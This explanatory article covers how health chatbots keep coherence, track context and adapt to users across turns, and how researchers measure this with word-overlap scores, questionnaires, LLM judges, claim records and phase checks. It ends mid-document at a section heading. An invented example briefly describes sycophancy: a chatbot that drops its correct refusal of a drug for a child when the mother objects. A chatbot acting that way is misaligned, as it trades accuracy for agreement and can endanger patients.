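# Coherence and adaptation in health chatbots: known shortcomings and how they are measured

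## What are coherence, context tracking and adaptation in a health chatbot?

A health chatbot is a program that answers health questions in conversation. Some health chatbots follow a prewritten script. Others run on a large language model (LLM), a system trained on large amounts of text that writes its reply piece by piece from the text it receives. After the chatbot replies, the user can add a detail, change the subject or return later to the first problem. One user message and the chatbot's reply make a turn, and a conversation with several turns is multi-turn.

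Coherence means that each reply fits the question and does not contradict the rest of the conversation. Context tracking means retaining facts, people and instructions mentioned earlier and using that information correctly later. Adaptation means fitting the content and wording of a reply to the person, including their medical history, circumstances, language and reading level. A health chatbot needs these abilities as well as medical knowledge, because a reply can be true in every sentence and still contradict the previous one, recommend a medicine to someone who has mentioned an allergy to it, or be unsuitable for the person asking.

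More than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness, according to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), published in June. That figure was probably already out of date, since Fortune's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (2026) reported the same one in January. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), from late July, gives more than 300 million. These are the company's own counts, and they include questions about insurance and healthy habits as well as symptoms. A survey by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024.

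### Scripted and LLM-based chatbots

Scripted chatbots are the older kind. *Conversational Agents for Older Adults' Health* (2025), a literature review, begins its history of chatbots with ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a psychotherapist. A modern scripted chatbot works through a decision tree. It recognises an input, follows the matching branch and shows the answer stored there. Often the user can only choose from a menu. *Reaching the last mile?* (Marsfeldt, Kasl and colleagues, 2026) examined design options for a chatbot for stroke survivors under European law. It gives the main advantage of a script as letting clinicians check every possible reply before anyone uses the product. But developers have to write a lot of script to cover the many ways people phrase things, and the conversation stays rigid. As late as July 2025, most publicly accessible mental health chatbots still ran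 on scripts written by psychotherapists, according to *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025).

An LLM-based chatbot generates each reply by repeatedly computing which piece of text is likely to come next, rather than choosing from stored answers. This lets it respond to sentences that nobody foresaw, but it also means that nobody can read all its possible replies in advance. Marsfeldt and colleagues knew of no purely generative model that had obtained a classification under the EU's medical device rules. The certified chatbot they name, Prof. Valmed, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages in a library of approved documents and a language model may then summarise or reword them. Retrieval ties the facts in a reply to a source, but it does not ensure that the reply fits the person or the rest of the conversation.

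Scripted and LLM-based chatbots tend to fail in different ways. The writer of a script can check its branches against one another to avoid contradictions, but if the script has no question about allergies, the conversation never covers them. A user can tell an LLM-based chatbot about an allergy in their own words, but the chatbot may not take it into account four messages later.

### How a model receives a conversation

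An LLM does not retain a conversation between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, describes the interface as "stateless", meaning that the developer's software sends the full conversation with every request. In the guide's example, the first request is a two-word greeting and comes to 12 tokens (a token is a word or fragment of a word, the unit in which models process text). The second request adds the reply and a new question, and comes to 30. By the sixth turn of a health conversation, the model receives five earlier questions, five earlier replies and the new question as one text. Developers can write the earlier replies themselves, which lets testers start a model partway through a prepared conversation. Anthropic also has a trial version of a service that stores the conversation, so that the software sends only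 the new message, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request.

A system prompt usually comes before the user's first message. It contains instructions from the operator, the company or hospital that runs the product. These might restrict the chatbot to questions about diabetes or require it to tell anyone with chest pain to seek emergency care.

All of this has to fit into the context window, the most text a model can take in at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory" and notes that a small one may limit coherence over a long conversation. When a conversation outgrows the window, a chat product can drop the oldest messages or condense them. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans*, Claude Sonnet 5 automatically condenses conversations in Anthropic's Cowork product at 500,000 tokens. Either method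 could remove the user's early mention of an allergy.

Context windows are now very large, though. Anthropic's *Parametric memory and context* gives a figure of up to a million tokens for the company's flagship models, which is about three copies of *Moby-Dick* and far more than an ordinary conversation about a rash would use. A current model that loses a fact within a few turns is therefore unlikely to have run out of room. Either the model had the fact in its input and did not use it, or the surrounding software never passed the fact on.

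*MDIA* (2026), a paper about a diagnostic system made of several cooperating AI agents, documents the second possibility in the software that researchers use for testing. Of the 525 test conversations in HealthBench Professional, a collection from OpenAI, 115 contain at least two user messages, with the later one refining or extending the first. The reference software passed on only the last message. In one case the system received "give me a table" and nothing about what the table should contain. Passing on the whole conversation raised the score, and the entire gain came from those 115 cases. A low score on the original setup would have looked like a fault in the model.

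Some products also have a memory, which is information about a user that the product stores and gives to the model as text alongside the question in later conversations. This information can go out of date. OpenAI warns users who connect their medical records to ChatGPT that a medicine may stay on the list after they have stopped taking it.

### Telling the properties apart

Accuracy means that a statement agrees with medical knowledge, and an examiner can often check it without knowing who asked. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), an Oxford study with 1,298 participants, acknowledges that LLMs now score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams, which test accuracy, and then examines how people fare with the models' help. An examiner needs the rest of the conversation to judge coherence and some knowledge of the patient to judge adaptation.

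Researchers do not use these words uniformly. In *Foundation metrics for evaluating effectiveness of healthcare conversations powered by generative AI*, Abbasian, Khatibi and colleagues (2024) treat "groundedness", the factual validity of a reply, as a separate measure from flow, logic and coherence, but class both measures under accuracy. They place personalisation, their nearest equivalent to adaptation, under empathy and split it into personalised conversation (how the chatbot communicates) and personalised suggestions (what it recommends). This division is useful because a chatbot can adopt a warm, familiar tone with a user and still give advice that doesn't suit them.

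The meaning of "coherence" varies even more. *SKG-Eval* (2026), a paper on scoring multi-turn dialogue, includes the instructions for two automatic markers. The first scores coherence and groundedness separately from 1 to 5, with coherence meaning that a single reply is consistent within itself. The second is instructed to ignore factual correctness and compare the reply only with the user's latest message. A chatbot could therefore get full marks for coherence from both while contradicting an earlier reply. A coherence score is hard to interpret without knowing how much of the conversation the marker was given.

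Coherence and context tracking overlap, but a chatbot can fail at one without failing at the other. Its replies are incoherent if it calls a medicine safe in turn 1 and dangerous in turn 4 when the user has added nothing in between. If the user mentions an allergy to a medicine in turn 2 and the chatbot recommends it in turn 4, the chatbot has lost track of a fact, even though its replies may not contradict each other. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a set of test conversations drawn from real patients' questions, gives the example of a patient who reveals at turn 3 that she is pregnant. The chatbot may then have to change its earlier advice, because repeating it would be consistent but possibly dangerous.

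Adaptation depends on context tracking, because a reply can hardly fit facts that the chatbot has stopped using. It also requires more than tracking, since a chatbot may retain every detail and still answer a frightened parent in the language of a drug leaflet. Users also very often leave out details that matter. The chatbot then needs context seeking, which means asking the user for missing facts that would change the advice.

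### A worked example

The person typing is not always the patient. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev et al., 2026) analysed more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026. One in seven of those about symptoms or conditions concerned someone else, such as a child, a partner or an ageing parent. OpenAI estimates that Americans sent more than 40 million ChatGPT messages a week in October about another person's healthcare, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). The invented conversation below has six turns and two patients.

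In turn 1, a mother writes that her son has had a fever since last night and asks what she should do. She doesn't mention his age, his temperature or any other symptoms. A chatbot that gives advice for an average child without asking any questions has failed at context seeking, even if the advice is accurate.

In turn 2 she says that he is three, and that a doctor told her to keep him off a certain medicine after it gave him a rash. She also wants short answers, because she is reading on her phone in the dark. The chatbot now has to keep track of his age, his allergy and her request for short answers. If it asks for his age again in the next reply, it has already failed to do so.

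In turn 3, the mother herself has a headache and wants to know whether she can take a tablet her own doctor prescribed. A chatbot could go wrong by giving advice meant for a three-year-old, or by warning her against the tablet because of a rash she never had. It could also correctly distinguish the mother from the child but still fail at adaptation, by approving the tablet without finding out what else she takes.

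In turn 4, she writes, "can he take it too?" "He" is the boy from turn 1 and "it" is the tablet from turn 3, while the answer depends on his age and allergy, which come from turn 2. *Thinking While Speaking* (2025), a paper on voice assistants, lists working out what such words refer to among the abilities that single-question tests cannot capture. If the chatbot takes "it" to mean an ordinary fever medicine from turn 1, it may say yes to the wrong drug. If it has the right drug but the wrong patient, it gives the boy an adult's answer. Even with both right, it may leave out the allergy. Everything that reply says about the tablet could be true, so a fact-checker who saw only the reply would find nothing to correct.

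Suppose the chatbot correctly says no in turn 4. In turn 5, the mother objects that her sister gives her own children half a tablet and they are fine. This is not medical evidence about the boy. If the chatbot gives way, it shows sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. It also fails at coherence, because its answer in turn 5 contradicts its answer in turn 4 without good reason.

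In turn 6 she asks what to do tonight. The reply has to give a disposition, which is a recommended course of action that can range from self-care to calling an ambulance. It might contradict the warning signs in the first reply, run to a page although she asked for short answers, or give the emergency number of a country she does not live in. Earlier mistakes also affect this reply, because the model's input includes its previous replies. A wrong "yes" from turn 4 is still in that input when the model writes turn 6.

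A product with memory can also carry a mistake into later conversations. If it saves a note that "the user" is allergic to the medicine, it has recorded the boy's allergy as his mother's, and that note may affect the advice she gets about her own prescription months later. Nothing in that later conversation would show her where the error came from.

### Terms used in testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The fever conversation could be one case. Some benchmarks are multiple-choice and count how often the model picks the right answer. Declining to pick any answer is called abstention. Free-text replies need a rubric, which is a list of criteria, often with points, for marking them. A rubric for turn 4 might give points for making clear that the answer is about the boy and take points away for overlooking his allergy. At OpenAI, physicians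 write the rubrics, which treat accuracy and context awareness as separate qualities.

Marking by hand is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that marks the replies of other models. They can also test a chatbot without people by using a simulated patient, a language model that plays a patient. *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026) describes a test that uses both to assess AMIE, a research system from Google. When AMIE asks the simulated patient to press on their abdomen, the patient might say "Sure" aloud while a caption describes a wince. An LLM judge then marks the whole dialogue against a rubric for that case.

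The result also depends on whether the marker knows who the user is (context-aware rating) or not (context-blind rating). Suppose the reply in turn 4 were "Yes, one tablet, with food." A context-blind marker might well pass it as ordinary advice about a common tablet, not knowing that the patient is three years old.

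## How is the quality of a health conversation measured?

Researchers measure the quality of a health conversation in five main ways. They count the words a reply shares with a reference answer, give users a questionnaire, ask experts for ratings, use an LLM as a judge, or keep a running record of the chatbot's claims and check each new reply against it. The same reply can score very differently under these methods, often because some cover more of the conversation than others.

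In an invented conversation about headaches, a woman mentions in turn 2 that she takes warfarin, a medicine that slows blood clotting, and asks whether she can have ibuprofen. The chatbot tells her not to, because taking the two together raises the risk of bleeding. In turn 4 she asks what helps a stiff lower back, and the chatbot recommends ibuprofen with food and gentle movement. This contradicts turn 2 and could cause a serious bleed, but a marker who read only turn 4 could give it full marks, because it is ordinary advice for back pain and answers her question.

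### Word overlap

BLEU and ROUGE are widely used word-overlap scores that compare a reply with a reference answer written in advance. Both count the runs of consecutive words the two texts have in common. BLEU measures precision, the share of the reply's runs that also occur in the reference. The version of ROUGE that Abbasian and colleagues describe combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's runs that also occur in the reply. The combination is the F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). All these scores run from 0 to 1.

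To show the weakness of this approach, Abbasian and colleagues scored two sentences that both recommend regular exercise and a balanced diet for the heart. One uses "exercise" and "important" where the other uses "physical activity" and "crucial". Although they mean the same thing, the pair got 0.39 on BLEU and 0.13 on ROUGE.

The opposite error, a high score for wrong advice, is more dangerous. Suppose the reference answer is "Do not give him the tablet tonight" and the chatbot writes "Do give him the tablet tonight". If overlap is measured in single words, precision is 100% because every word of the reply occurs in the reference. Recall is six words out of seven, so F1 is 0.92 even though the reply gives the opposite advice.

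Newer scores such as BERTScore compare words by similarity of meaning, so they handle paraphrase better. They still need a reference, and a reference answer to the question about back pain would probably recommend ibuprofen too, unless its writer had read turn 2. Conversations also develop differently with different chatbots, so a reference written in advance may no longer fit by the fourth turn.

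### Questionnaires

Users can report whether a chatbot was confusing or tiresome, which a word count can't measure. The System Usability Scale (SUS) is a questionnaire about how easy a product is to use. It isn't tied to any technology, so researchers can use it to compare a chatbot with a website, for example. In *Technical Metrics Used to Evaluate Health Care Chatbots*, Abd-Alrazaq, Safi and colleagues (2020) proposed the SUS as a standard measure for the field, but they also cited studies suggesting that conventional usability methods may be less accurate for health chatbots.

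Other researchers have therefore written questionnaires specifically for chatbots, including the Chatbot Usability Questionnaire and the Bot Usability Scale (BUS-11). *Framework for Guiding the Development of High-Quality Conversational Agents in Healthcare* (Denecke, 2023) recommends the BUS-11, in which users rate eleven statements on a five-point scale. The statements cover access to the chatbot's functions, the quality of those functions, the quality of the conversation and information, privacy, and response time. One of them is that the chatbot "was able to keep track of context".

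The woman with the stiff back might well agree with that statement if she has forgotten the warning from turn 2. Another statement, about whether the replies felt accurate, measures the user's confidence in them rather than their accuracy. Because users fill in the form after the conversation, a low rating for context doesn't show the developer which reply went wrong.

### What the reviews of 2019 to 2024 recorded

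For years questionnaires were nevertheless the main instrument. The reviews that document this are now history, because most of the systems in them were scripted and the newest predate today's LLM-based chatbots. Abd-Alrazaq and colleagues searched the literature in November 2019 and found 65 studies that had evaluated a health chatbot on technical grounds, as opposed to its effect on patients' health. In 53 of them the chatbot followed predefined rules. The studies used 27 different metrics between them, including these:

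| What the researchers measured | Studies (of 65) |
|---|---|
| Usability | 37 |
| Whether the chatbot understood the user | 20 |
| Appropriateness of replies | 15 |
| Comprehensibility of replies | 14 |
| Resemblance to a human | 14 |
| Empathy | 10 |
| Repetitiveness | 9 |
| Flexibility in handling the dialogue | 2 |
| Context awareness | 1 |

Of the 37 usability studies, 24 relied on a single question to users, and only nine used an established questionnaire such as the SUS. The one study of context awareness, which tested a chatbot for managing medication, also measured it by asking users. Samples were small, with 50 participants or fewer in 38 of the 61 studies that reported sample size. Context may have been neglected partly because the chatbot led the dialogue in 58 of the 65 studies, and a program that asks all the questions has less to keep track of than one that lets the user change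 the subject.

Computer scientists were no more thorough in evaluating their systems. *The AI Doctor Is In* (Valizadeh and Parde, 2022) examined 70 papers from before 2021 that described complete health dialogue systems. Of these, 28 reported evaluations with people only, seven with automatic measures only, and nine with both. The other 26 did not specify any evaluation. Evaluations with people had an average of 26 participants.

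Adaptation was also rarely measured directly. In *The Personalization of Conversational Agents in Health Care*, Kocaballi, Berkovsky and colleagues (2019) found 13 studies of systems that accepted free text or speech and had some personalisation feature. Only two assessed those features directly. In one, users of a virtual mindfulness coach rated its customised feedback, its most successful feature, at 0.3 on a scale from −2 to +2. In the other, 29 of 34 participants found that tailored feedback helped them with exercise and sun protection. The other 11 studies measured things like satisfaction, engagement or symptoms of depression, so the effect of personalisation can't be separated from that of the rest of the system.

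Nearly all the personalisation concerned content, such as reminders and progress reports. Only two systems changed how they talked. The mindfulness coach switched between teaching, relational and motivational styles, and a telephone pain diary asked shorter questions in follow-up sessions.

The reviews contain much more about what researchers measured than about how often the chatbots failed, but they do report a few failures. One telephone system for people with high blood pressure had speech recognition rates between 41% and 81%, and 19 of its 93 dialogues with experienced users did not reach a conclusion. *Design and Evaluation Challenges of Conversational Agents in Health Care and Well-being* (Kocaballi, Sezgin and colleagues, 2022) collected accounts of difficulties from 17 projects. At least nine reported trouble with personalisation, such as fitting replies to the user's context or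 serving a patient and a carer who share one device. Seven had problems recognising speech or detecting the topic. These accounts are the developers' own and do not include failure rates.

Denecke's framework for scripted chatbots with written input and output covers more of the ways such systems can fail. It borrows eight questions from the TRINDI checklist, an older tool for testing dialogue systems. Five concern what the user says: whether the chatbot can cope with an answer that contains more, less or different information than it asked for, with inconsistent information, and with a user who says what is *not* the case. The other three concern context: whether the chatbot recognises a change of context, can clarify an unclear one, and uses personal data to shape its answers.

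The framework also includes the fallback rate, which is the number of times the chatbot gives a stock reply because it has no suitable answer, divided by the number of user messages. Three stock replies to 20 messages make a rate of 15%. The measure is sensible for scripted chatbots but close to useless for LLM-based ones, which can have a rate near zero because they reply fluently even to messages they have misinterpreted. Denecke acknowledges that the framework needs more work before it suits more complex systems. Five of the twelve invited experts had reviewed it, but nobody had yet tried it while developing a chatbot.

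In 2024, Abbasian and colleagues proposed four groups of metrics designed for LLMs. Accuracy includes factual validity, conciseness, up-to-dateness and robustness to oddly worded input. Trustworthiness covers safety, privacy, bias and whether users can follow the chatbot's reasoning. Empathy covers emotional support, health literacy, fairness and personalisation, and performance covers the memory and computing power the model needs. The right score also depends on the user, the medical field and the task. For example, a doctor may want an exact dose, while a patient needs a more cautious answer.

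This was an evaluation plan that was not tested on any chatbots. None of its metrics specifically measures whether a chatbot remembers facts from earlier turns. The closest are personalisation, which includes the use of past interactions, and a flow and coherence score, which averages how sensible, specific and interesting the replies are. The ibuprofen recommendation could score quite well on that average.

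### Experts and LLM judges

An expert who reads the whole transcript should recognise the problem in turn 4 at once. But experts are expensive and don't always agree, so Abbasian and colleagues recommend having several people from the relevant medical fields rate the same replies. Researchers usually express agreement between raters as kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. *All Required, In Order* (Kulkarni, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agreement falls steeply as conversations lengthen. A rubric, such as those in OpenAI's HealthBench, can help by giving every rater the same criteria.

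LLM judges are cheaper and can read thousands of conversations. *SKG-Eval* (May 2026) tested how much seeing the whole conversation helps them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated replies from 1 to 5, first with only the current question and reply, then with the full history as well. The paper also tested its own method, which keeps a running record of claims. The first two columns below give the correlation between each method's scores for whole conversations and human ratings, where 1 means that both rank the conversations in the same order. MT-Bench conversations have two turns, and MultiChallenge conversations are longer. The last column gives each method's F1 score on conversations with planted contradictions and changes of topic. This score combines the share of planted faults that the method found with the share of its alarms that were correct.

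| Method | MT-Bench | MultiChallenge | Planted faults (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, current turn only | 0.57 | 0.49 | 48% |
| GPT-4o, full history | 0.66 | 0.61 | 60% |
| Running record | 0.73 | 0.74 | 80% |

The judge did better on every test when given the history, but it still did worse on long conversations than on short ones. LLM judges can also give scores that are too high to be informative. In another test, with conversations from six models, an LLM judge gave each model an average between 0.95 and 0.99 out of 1, and it gave its highest score to the model that human raters ranked fourth.

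These results need some caution because the conversations were general, not medical, and a current model might be a much better judge than GPT-4o. The planted faults came from only six conversations, which the developers of the rival method had designed to test that method's own detectors. *SKG-Eval* also wrongly reports a Kendall's tau of 0.73 between the LLM judge's ranking of the six models and the human ranking. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by all pairs. The printed scores put ten of the 15 pairs in the same order and five in the opposite order, which gives 0.33. The running record gets a perfect 1.00 on this measure, but the third and fourth models are only 0.001 apart. The finding that a judge does better with the history than without it is more secure, though unsurprising.

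### A running record of claims

After each reply, the method in *SKG-Eval* uses a small language model to extract the claims, rather than asking a model for an overall impression. Each claim is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "skipping breakfast – slows – metabolism". The software stores each triple with its turn number and merges subjects that mean nearly the same thing. It then scores the reply on relevance to the current question, connection to the earlier conversation, and logical coherence, each from 0 to 1.

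For logical coherence, fixed rules compare the new triples with the old ones. They look for a negation, a pair of opposites such as "increases" and "reduces", a changed number or a clash in meaning. Each alarm has a confidence value, and the logic score is 1 minus the highest of these. In an ordinary conversation the three scores combine as follows:

quality = 0.5 × relevance + 0.2 × connection + 0.3 × logic

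The paper gives the example of a conversation about breakfast. The chatbot claims in turn 1 that skipping breakfast slows the metabolism, then in turn 4 that it has no effect on metabolic rate. The second reply is relevant (0.80) and well connected to the conversation (1), but the negation rule detects a contradiction with a confidence of 0.95, so the logic score is only 0.05. The weighted average is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.015 = 0.615, which is above the pass mark of 0.60 despite the contradiction. A further rule therefore caps the total at 0.40 whenever the logic score is below 0.60, and the reply fails.

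The software also identifies the two conflicting claims, so a person can check its result more easily than a bare rating from an LLM judge. Scoring 1,000 turns cost $0.71, compared with $27.10 for GPT-4o with the full history.

However, the rules can raise false alarms. In turn 3 of the same example, the chatbot mentions that carbohydrates are the body's preferred fuel. This doesn't contradict anything in the conversation, but it gets a logic score of 0.55. Under the paper's rule, that reply should have failed too, although it passes in the example.

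The software may also count a necessary change of advice as a contradiction. It ignores an old claim if the user has asked for a change, such as a new slogan for a coffee brand, but the patient in *ThReadMed-QA* who reveals her pregnancy has not asked for anything to change.

Whether the method would catch the ibuprofen reply depends on how the extraction model words the claims. If it records "patient – should not take – ibuprofen" in turn 2 and "patient – can take – ibuprofen" in turn 4, the negation rule can compare the two. If it records turn 4 as "ibuprofen – relieves – back pain", the method may find no conflict. *SKG-Eval* lists badly extracted claims among its most common sources of error and says it may miss contradictions that take knowledge of the world to recognise. Those are probably a large share of the contradictions that matter in medicine. The method also checks only whether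 the chatbot's claims are consistent with each other, so it would not penalise a chatbot that repeated the same wrong dose in every turn.

### Reply, conversation or phase

Evaluators also have to decide whether to score each answer or the whole session once it is over. Abbasian and colleagues draw this distinction and consider word-overlap scores better suited to single answers. Scoring each answer shows where a fault lies, but averaging the scores can hide it. For example, five replies at 0.9 and one dangerous reply at 0.1 average 0.77. Some benchmarks score each reply but also compare it with the ones before it, to measure consistency or to trace how one error leads to the next. A single score for the whole session can reflect a contradiction between turns, but it doesn't show which turn to fix.

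Kulkarni and colleagues, who work at two AI companies, proposed a third unit in January 2026. They divide a consultation into phases, each of which is something that has to happen, such as confirming the patient's identity or asking about warning signs. For each phase the evaluator records when it first started, when it was first properly complete, whether it passed, and the words in the transcript that prove it. A conversation has to meet two conditions:

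- **Coverage:** every required phase has passed.
- **OrderSafe:** for every pair of phases whose order matters for safety, the first finished before the second started.

One missing phase or one premature start fails the whole conversation, because scores are not averaged. The requirements can depend on earlier answers. For example, a chatbot does not need to ask about the price of a medicine that the insurer restricts.

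In the main demonstration, an LLM-based agent asked an insurer by telephone about a patient's cover for two medicines. The agent completed every required phase, so the call met the first condition. It failed the second, and therefore failed overall, because the discussion of cover started at the 42nd utterance, before the identity check finished at the 52nd. A later correction couldn't change this result, because the evaluator records the earliest start. Marking the replies one at a time could easily have missed the error, as each could be polite and correct.

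The other demonstration used a staged interview between a doctor and a patient with a cough. The critical rule was that the doctor must ask about warning signs, such as coughing up blood, before proposing any tests. The interview passed. These two conversations illustrate the method, but they are too few to establish how often its verdicts are correct, and neither was between a chatbot and a patient.

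Phases suit consultations whose necessary steps can be listed beforehand. They are a good way to detect omissions, which other methods easily overlook because an omission leaves no faulty sentence to mark down. They are less suited to the ibuprofen conversation. If the required phases were "find out what else the patient takes" and "recommend a treatment", the chatbot would have completed both in the right order. It would pass unless the second phase's rubric also required the treatment to be safe with the medicines the patient had named in the first.

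## Do answers get worse as a conversation goes on?

A long conversation is more likely than a short one to contain a wrong answer, even if the chatbot's accuracy stays the same throughout. In *Correctness, Harmfulness, and Diversity of Large Language Models for Colonoscopy Preparation Assistance*, human raters compared the replies of four models with a medical centre's instructions for preparing for a colonoscopy. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from 2025, was right in 90.8% of turns but in only 62% of whole dialogues, which averaged five turns. A constant error rate would produce this result if one wrong reply is enough to fail a dialogue, because 0.908 to the fifth power is about 0.62. The best model, o3, was right in 93.5% of turns and 76% of dialogues.

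Later replies score lower in most tests, but researchers disagree about why. Follow-up questions may be harder. The model may be building on its own earlier mistakes, or it may be bad at combining facts that arrive in separate messages. The reason matters to developers because removing a model's earlier mistakes from its input would not help if the later questions were just harder.

### Follow-up questions from real patients

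*ThReadMed-QA*, from March 2026, is built from conversations on r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals answer patients' questions. The researchers started with about 1.8 million posts from 2015 to 2023. They kept threads in which a patient talked only to verified professionals, asked at least two follow-up questions and got an answer to every one. This left 2,437 threads with 8,204 questions, from which they drew a test set of 238 threads with 948 questions.

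Each model answered the patient's first question, then received the real follow-up along with the conversation so far, including its own earlier reply. GPT-4o marked every reply against the physician's answer to the same question. A reply got 1 if it matched the physician's explanation, next steps, warnings and level of urgency without adding any errors. It got 0.5 if it was useful but had one important gap, such as a missing warning, and 0 if it contained a harmful error, dealt with the wrong problem or was dangerously wrong about urgency. These are the averages, multiplied by 100:

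| Model | First turn | Second turn | Third turn | Fourth to sixth turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |

All five models scored significantly lower on the third turn than on the first. GPT-5 lost 16.2 points, or 22% of its first score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 25.0 points, or 35%. The paper's discussion gives these losses as 11% and 27.5%, which doesn't match its table. The two models with the highest first scores lost the most, but GPT-5 scored highest at every stage. The versions of GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 date from August and October 2025, and the other three models are older.

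However, at least two thirds of each model's drop in score came between the first and second turns, and the average scores barely changed after the third. The last column also includes only the longer threads, so it describes a different group of patients.

Some of the drop may come from how the replies were scored. The judge was given the current question, the physician's answer and the model's reply, but not the earlier turns. A patient's first post usually describes the whole problem, while a follow-up might only be "so should I stop taking it?" If a chatbot gave a warning in its first reply and the physician gave the same warning in the third, the judge would treat it as missing from the chatbot's third reply. Some later messages are not questions. If a patient writes "That makes sense" and the physician responds with a safety warning, a chatbot that only replies politely can get a zero.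 The researchers had also not yet validated the judge's scores against physicians' ratings.

### Swings in quality and runs of errors

An average doesn't tell a patient whether the replies within one conversation are equally reliable. *ThReadMed-QA* therefore introduces the Conversational Consistency Score (CCS), which is based on the gap between the best and worst reply in each conversation:

CCS = 1 − the average, over all conversations, of (highest score − lowest score)

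For example, suppose three conversations have the scores (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1, 0.5). The gaps are 1, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.5, so the CCS is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A chatbot that is always wrong scores (0, 0, 0) in every conversation. Its gaps are all zero, so it gets a perfect CCS of 1. Similarly, Llama 3.3 70B had the lowest average marks of the five models but the highest CCS, 0.64, because its marks were consistently mediocre. GPT-5 had a CCS of 0.52 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.45.

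CCS has two other weaknesses. It tends to be lower for longer conversations, because an extra turn can widen the gap between the best and worst marks but never narrow it. It is also based on marks rather than content, so two half-right replies that contradict each other count as perfectly consistent. The same paper reports a more informative figure, the share of conversations that contained both a fully correct and a completely wrong reply. This was 27.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 16.8% for GPT-5 and 8.0% for Llama.

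The second new measure, the Error Propagation Rate (EPR), is the probability that a wrong reply follows a wrong reply:

EPR = P(next score = 0 | current score = 0)

GPT-5 gave a wrong reply 38.6% of the time after an error (its EPR) and 6.3% of the time after a fully correct reply, so a wrong reply was about six times as likely after an error. For the other models, the ratio ranged from 1.9 to 4.2. GPT-5 had the highest ratio mainly because it rarely failed after a correct reply. Its EPR was similar to those of the other models, which were between 35% and 44%.

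*ThReadMed-QA* interprets these figures as a sign that errors compound, but they would look much the same if some threads were just harder than others. For example, a chatbot might give two replies in each of 100 threads, with the first having no influence on the second. Each reply has a 5% chance of being wrong in the 80 easy threads and a 50% chance in the 20 hard ones. On average, the first reply will be wrong in 4 easy threads and 10 hard ones, and the second will also be wrong in 5.2 of those 14, an EPR of 37%. Of the 86 threads that began with a correct reply, 8.8 will have a wrong second reply, or 10%. Errors are then more than three times as likely after an error as after a correct reply, although no error has caused another. A patient with a rare disease or a confusing history could easily produce a hard thread.

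### Replacing the chatbot's answers with a physician's

To find out whether a model's earlier mistakes cause its later ones, researchers have to change the earlier replies and measure the effect on later ones. *ThReadMed-QA* did this from the second turn on, replacing all of the model's previous replies with the physician's real answers and changing nothing else. If the model's own mistakes had been misleading it, its scores should have recovered.

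| Model | First turn | Third turn, after its own replies | Third turn, after the physician's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 59.0 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 47.3 | 50.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 42.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.1 | 35.7 |

Instead, GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama did even worse. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved a little, and Gemini's change was too small to distinguish from chance. The paper concludes that answers decline mainly because follow-up questions are intrinsically harder, rather than because of the model's own errors.

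The result counts against the idea that models are mainly misled by their own mistakes, because all five scored lower on the third turn than on the first even when a physician's replies replaced their own. But it is weaker evidence that the later questions are harder. The paper calculates difficulty's share of the fall by dividing the fall with the physician's replies by the fall with the model's own. For GPT-5 this is 25.2 ÷ 16.2, or 156%. Difficulty can't explain more than 100% of the fall, so replacing the replies must itself have affected the score.

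Length is one possible reason. The physicians' answers averaged 62 words and the models' between 227 and 386, so the replacement removed most of the chatbot's text from the conversation. *ThReadMed-QA* suggests that the models' own replies had served as useful scaffolding. The models may also have adopted the physicians' brevity. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, found that replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries made its next replies about 25% shorter. A short reply has less room for the warnings and next steps that the rubric requires. Longer replies did not score better in the ordinary run, but nearly all the replies in that run were far longer than a physician's. *ThReadMed-QA* gives answer lengths only for that run, so the idea that the models became briefer is a guess.

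The ordinary run also has a problem, because the patients wrote their follow-ups in reply to a physician, not to the chatbot. A patient might answer a question that the chatbot never asked, or refer to "the second one" on a list that it never wrote. This mismatch, which wouldn't occur in a real chat, could lower scores from the second turn onwards. Replacing the chatbot's earlier replies with the physician's removes the mismatch and makes the earlier replies more accurate, both of which should help the chatbot. It also makes them much shorter, which may hurt. The table shows only the combined effect.

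Rewriting each follow-up as a complete question and asking it in a new conversation would test difficulty more directly. Exams allow a similar test because their questions don't depend on each other. *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models on the AAP in-service examination* gave GPT-5 a dental exam in two ways. When the model received the whole exam in one session, its odds of a correct answer fell by 0.3% with each question. When it received the questions separately, they fell by 0.2%, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two rates is tiny. Claude Sonnet 4 received the questions separately, and its odds still fell by 0.5% per question. The later questions were probably harder for it, since there was no earlier conversation to cause the decline.

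### A task that arrives in pieces

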